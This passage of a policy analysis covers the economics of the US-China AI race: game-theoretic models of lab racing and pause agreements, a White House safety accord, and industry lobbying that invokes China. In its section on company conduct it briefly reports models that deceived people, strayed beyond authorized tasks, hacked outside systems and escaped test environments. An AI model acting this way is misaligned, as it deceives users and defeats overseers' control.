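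The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan takes it, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, and sets the contest's decisiveness to produce that split. The 69 months follows from these and other assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. The safest conclusion is that a common rule could slow the labs a great deal. The exact rule derived from the model leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research, which is close to a halt.

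One lab's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slowed to the level a common rule would set, the others would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution.

In Gan's model, if every lab published everything, this would work as well as a common rule, because no lab could get ahead. The Chinese companies that give away their models' weights do only part of this, because they release the weights late and the weights don't reveal all the research behind them. If American labs published everything, China would have access to it too.

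### Two countries

A rule covering all American labs would not bind Chinese ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower country that starts six months behind and learns most of what it knows from the leader. If the leader's labs obeyed the 0.06% rule, the follower would overtake them in about 14 months.

Some domestic safety rules would raise the global danger. A cap on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe at the leader's own labs from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. This supports both the industry's argument that America should not slow down alone and the case for an agreement with China.

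In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than pausing. The countries must pay for monitoring that gives them this chance of detecting cheating in time.

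The monitoring becomes more expensive during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret program would need less and less time to catch up with the frozen leader:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
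| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The two countries can sustain voluntary cooperation through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation can last through month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. The five-year US-China pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much more favorable conditions than these.

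These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose, some without evidence. If a race carries the scenario's own 80% risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to do so isn't credible, and an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the scenario's risk at full speed is 25%, cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The model also counts only the financial cost of monitoring, although inspections could expose military secrets.

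Near-equal rivals have less time to react. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement could start. By Colin Kahl's figures, China still has far less compute than the US. American export controls help maintain that gap, so they could make a pause easier to enforce but also make China less willing to agree to one.

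Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary its severity. If governments think losing control of superintelligence would be less bad than losing to the rival, both race. If they think it would be much worse, both pause even without a treaty. In between, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the follower races. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level.

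The reasoning is the same as in the $5 trillion example and is sound, though limited. The evidence that governments are moving toward a pause is weaker, because much of it is open letters and opinion polls. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The warning about human survival in *Qiushi* is better evidence, at least for China, because officials in Beijing read the journal as guidance.

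### What companies have done

Some companies have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, arguing that it would then add little to the danger. If every company reasons this way, one careless release could lead the whole industry to loosen its standards.

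Company leaders also say they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis replied "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements don't commit the companies to anything, but they are what one would expect from firms in the position these models describe.

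OpenAI has since taken a more costly step by dropping the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Chief executive Sam Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

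OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a model despite competition. It is not strong evidence that OpenAI has slowed down, because the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Those faults also make it a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to shelve it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

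Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models got outside their test environments. These incidents suggest that safety margins were too thin, but they don't show that competition was the reason, let alone competition with China, since these companies also compete with each other.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed a safety agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The signatories were Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the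 controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start." The accord mentions possible later laws but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

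Audits could still reduce the danger if they made companies do more safety work. In Gan's model of three labs, raising the share of compute for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing faster. A common rule on speed, with the same safety work, would lower it to 4%. No Chinese company signed the accord described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The same newsletter covers Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

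Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, and in July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The two leaders' Washington summit in September produced no major breakthroughs, but they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

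Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that this has "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs need to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days before the meeting.

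Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI. The incident channel could help each government learn of accidents sooner, and perhaps take the danger more seriously. But a pause would require each side to know whether the other had stopped. That takes chip counts, data center inspections and declarations of computing power, none of which are in the reported terms.

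## How companies use the race with China to ask for subsidies and lighter regulation

American technology companies have used the race with China to ask the federal government for favors since about 2017. A company describes a Chinese threat and presents its own request as the answer. If the government agrees, the company gets most of the benefit and the public shares the cost. A $13 billion subsidy, for instance, costs the average American household about $100, so the company has far more reason to lobby for it than any household has to lobby against it.

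Threats to national security are useful for seeking subsidies and lighter regulation because outsiders can seldom check them. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US, Transformer reports. American private investment in AI was about 12 times China's in 2024, but Wang may have meant military spending, which is much harder to verify. Such claims are also hard to refute later, because the favors seem to have worked if the US stays ahead, and the US seems to need more of them if it falls behind.

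Both parties respond to appeals to the race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", though the record is more mixed than that.

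| Year | Who asked | Request | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | Billions in federal funding | Failed |
| 2018 | Facebook | No strict limits on big technology companies | Congress imposed none in the years that followed |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | Succeeded, but a narrower law followed |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Left out of the AI Action Plan |
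| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data center construction | In the AI Action Plan |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Google | Federal override of state AI laws | Executive order, but no statute |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Chip tax credit for data centers | No sign that Congress has acted |
| 2025 | Nvidia | Looser chip export controls | Some sales allowed, then tighter rules in November 2026 |

Companies have done best when they wanted to stop a law or when the president could act alone, and worst when they needed Congress to pass a law. These successes don't prove that the China argument worked. For example, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, before OpenAI had sent in its proposals for the Action Plan.

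### From Facebook to OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors if their work on technologies such as facial recognition was restricted. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, his prepared notes also included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

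In 2017, Sam Altman began warning American intelligence officials about a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to New Yorker reporting summarized in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. He said OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars from the government. When the officials asked for a source, Altman replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

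The same reporting describes a proposal by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called this "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". OpenAI denies taking any such plan seriously. The contest model shows why the idea would appeal to a supplier. If two governments come to value the prize at $2,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion, their combined spending at r = 1 doubles from $500 billion to $1,000 billion. Each government's chance of winning stays the same, but the market for a company that sells to both doubles.

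By March 2025, AI companies routinely cited the race with China when lobbying. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported that the company also cited China as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

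### The tax credit and the "backstop"

OpenAI asked for money more directly in October 2025. In a letter to the White House, Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, warned of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He asked for faster permits, a national reserve of metals, and loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers. He also wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, grid equipment and AI data centers.

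The chips tax credit is worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If all $500 billion of the Stargate plan had qualified, taxpayers would have paid $175 billion, or about $1,300 per household.

AI companies might not have kept much of the credit. Suppose two equal companies compete for a market position worth $1,000 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending (r = 1). Each spends $250 billion. If both get a 35% credit, each raises its spending to about $385 billion, of which taxpayers cover $135 billion. Each company still pays $250 billion itself and still has an even chance of winning. Their combined extra spending, about $269 billion, goes to builders, utilities and chipmakers. If only one company got the credit, it would benefit far more, with its expected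 gain rising from $250 billion to about $367 billion.

A few days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the financing of data centers. Friar then said that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and Altman denied wanting a bailout. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused OpenAI of seeking loan guarantees that could prop up its own data centers. Lehane's letter supports only part of this accusation, because the loan guarantees it sought were for makers of products such as copper, electrical steel and transformers. Only the tax credit would have gone to data centers.

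OpenAI relied on Nvidia's guarantee for its Ohio campus, and in return Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier, according to *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* (Hess, 2026). But the federal government controls the site's power, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a say in who would get it. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken to Lutnick about the site by July. This resembles Krueger's import licenses, because companies are courting the official who hands out something scarce.

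The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that critics who complain of deregulation overlook government support for AI companies. According to its policy brief, the government takes stakes in AI suppliers, opens foreign markets for them and reduces the risk of building data centers.

### State AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He said he objected mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, so the China argument may have had little influence on the veto. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish safety plans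 and report serious incidents.

The industry then turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

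In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original act, and the state replaced it without a court ruling. The lawsuits may have won the industry a concession that Congress would not give it.

Proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws have moved closer to the states' position. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits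 and incident reporting. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January, so a law that simply overrides state rules now looks unlikely.

Companies tend to treat two arguments as one. Fifty different sets of state rules are expensive to follow, which is a reason to have one national rule, though that rule could be strict. Companies use the race with China to argue that it should be light.

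### What the election money bought

In August 2025, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It started with about $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

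The largest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The two networks together spent about $23 million on a choice between two candidates who both favored safety measures, since Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety.

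After that, the industry mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of its direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The most it spent on one of these races was $4.8 million, to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

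Even so, $79 million is very little compared with the favors at stake. Economists call this the Tullock paradox, because Tullock was puzzled that lobbying costs so little compared with what it seems to win. Two equal contestants for a $175 billion tax credit should spend $87.5 billion between them at r = 1. Spending $79 million to win that credit would break even if it raised the chance of success by only about 1 in 2,200. The comparison is loose, since the super PACs care more about regulation than about tax credits, and the $79 million leaves out lobbyists, advertising and donations such as the $1 million that Nvidia, Microsoft and others each gave to Trump's inauguration. But even ten times as much would be less than half a percent of the credit.

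One explanation is that money buys less political influence than people think. Politicians can't openly sell a tax credit, and voters may punish those who seem to. A company also has less reason to pay for a favor that its competitors will share.

If lobbying is this cheap, most of the waste must come from the policies it buys. Suppose the 35% credit leads companies to build $100 billion of data centers they would not otherwise have built. Those data centers must be worth between 65 cents and a dollar for every dollar they cost. If their value is spread evenly over that range, the average loss is 17.5 cents per dollar, or $17.5 billion in total, more than 200 times what the super PACs spent. The credit for data centers that companies would have built anyway is a transfer from taxpayers, not a waste in itself. Blocking a safety rule could cost more. A rule that cut the chance of a $5 trillion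 disaster by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion. By the same reasoning, lobbying that blocks a useless rule benefits the public, regardless of who pays for it.

### Two critiques

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the industry's position, which is to give up safety rules now, win the race, and fix any problems later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three premises are all true, and that all three are false.

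The first claim is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this, citing Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. The MMLU result is weak evidence, because scores bunch together when every model gets close to the maximum. The ranking has no maximum score, so it doesn't have this problem. The later success of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, also supports Abiri. However, even a short lead could be decisive in a runaway takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

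The second premise is that regulation slows companies down enough to matter. Abiri relies largely on research into environmental rules, which mostly finds that they have small effects on competitiveness and lead to some extra innovation. AI rules that require companies to publish a safety plan or report an incident may have similar effects, but this can't be true of every AI rule. In the models of racing, some of the danger comes from speed itself, so a rule that reduces that danger has to slow somebody down.

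Finally, the security gained by being first must exceed the new dangers of going fast. For Abiri, these include cyberattacks and disinformation, then biological weapons that are easier to make, then systems that nobody can control. Abiri's own evidence makes this comparison harder to judge. If Chinese developers can match American models within months and give their own away, American rules won't keep dangerous abilities out of the world for long. Those rules could still prevent accidents in American labs and make American companies pay for harm they cause.

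Abiri finds a milder version of the same trade-off in Beijing, where regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their 2023 draft rules on generative AI but kept the political censorship.

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, had already argued in *US-China AI Race* (2023) that industry and security officials use the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support. The history above largely supports this. In a later op-ed, Glickman, Kak and Myers West add that arms-race logic makes any restraint on companies look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. The second claim is true but modest, since state backing has sometimes worked. Taiwan's government put up nearly half the money for TSMC, now the world's leading chipmaker.

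AI Now also objects to what the economist Daniela Gabor calls the "de-risking state", in which, as AI Now sees it, private investors collect the profits while the government bears most of the risk. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites the railroads as a precedent. In the 1860s Washington gave them land and 30-year loans with few conditions to protect ordinary customers. Some farmers later paid up to twice as much per ton for a short haul as shippers on competitive routes paid for a longer one. Congress began regulating the railroads in 1887. The United States did get its railroads, so this is a better argument for attaching conditions to subsidies than for refusing them.

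### When the companies may be right

Some of OpenAI's requests address real market failures, even though the company could profit from them. One transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete, and no single company can fix the permitting system that allows this. A buyer of chips or rare earths has little reason to pay extra for a supplier outside China or Taiwan, although the whole country would benefit from having such a supplier in a war.

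Nor did companies invent Washington's fear of China. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the 2022 chip controls came largely from officials with backgrounds in security research, and they went against the interests of Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry. (Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also financed some of the research groups involved.)

Companies also use the rivalry with China to argue for opposite policies on chip controls. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Its supporters in the administration argue that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls and warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it gets powerful AI first. Each position suits the company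 that holds it. New restrictions in 2025 were expected to reduce Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, while Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers who can't get them.

### Telling sincere claims from rent-seeking

The most useful test is whether a company backs measures against the same threat even when those measures cost it money. It also helps to ask whether the company's request would reduce the threat it describes, and whether it would still make the request if its rivals got the benefit.

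OpenAI's October letter passes some of these tests and fails others. The threat it cited was a shortage of electricity. Transmission lines and transformer factories would ease the shortage for everyone on the grid, including OpenAI's competitors. A tax credit for data centers would make it worse, because data centers use electricity. Lehane attached no conditions to the credit, such as repayment or access for smaller companies, and none of the letter's main requests would cost OpenAI much. The grid proposals could pass as sincere policy advice, but the data center credit looks like rent-seeking.

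Nvidia fails the cost test on chip exports because it is asking for permission to sell more. Anthropic's support for export controls does little better by itself, because the controls hold back its rivals. But in September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling its models to Chinese-controlled companies, which one of its executives estimated would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It has also given millions to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, which would bind Anthropic too. Critics reply that regulation hurts small competitors more than large ones, and refusing Chinese customers also makes it harder for them to copy Anthropic's models. Even so, Anthropic has given up more money for its position than Nvidia has for its own, which makes it more likely that Anthropic believes what it says about China.

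Whether Anthropic is right is a separate question. Nvidia's argument assumes that China will keep using American chips if it can buy them, and that assumption can be checked regardless of Nvidia's motives. Beijing discouraged some Nvidia purchases in 2025, which is evidence against the assumption.
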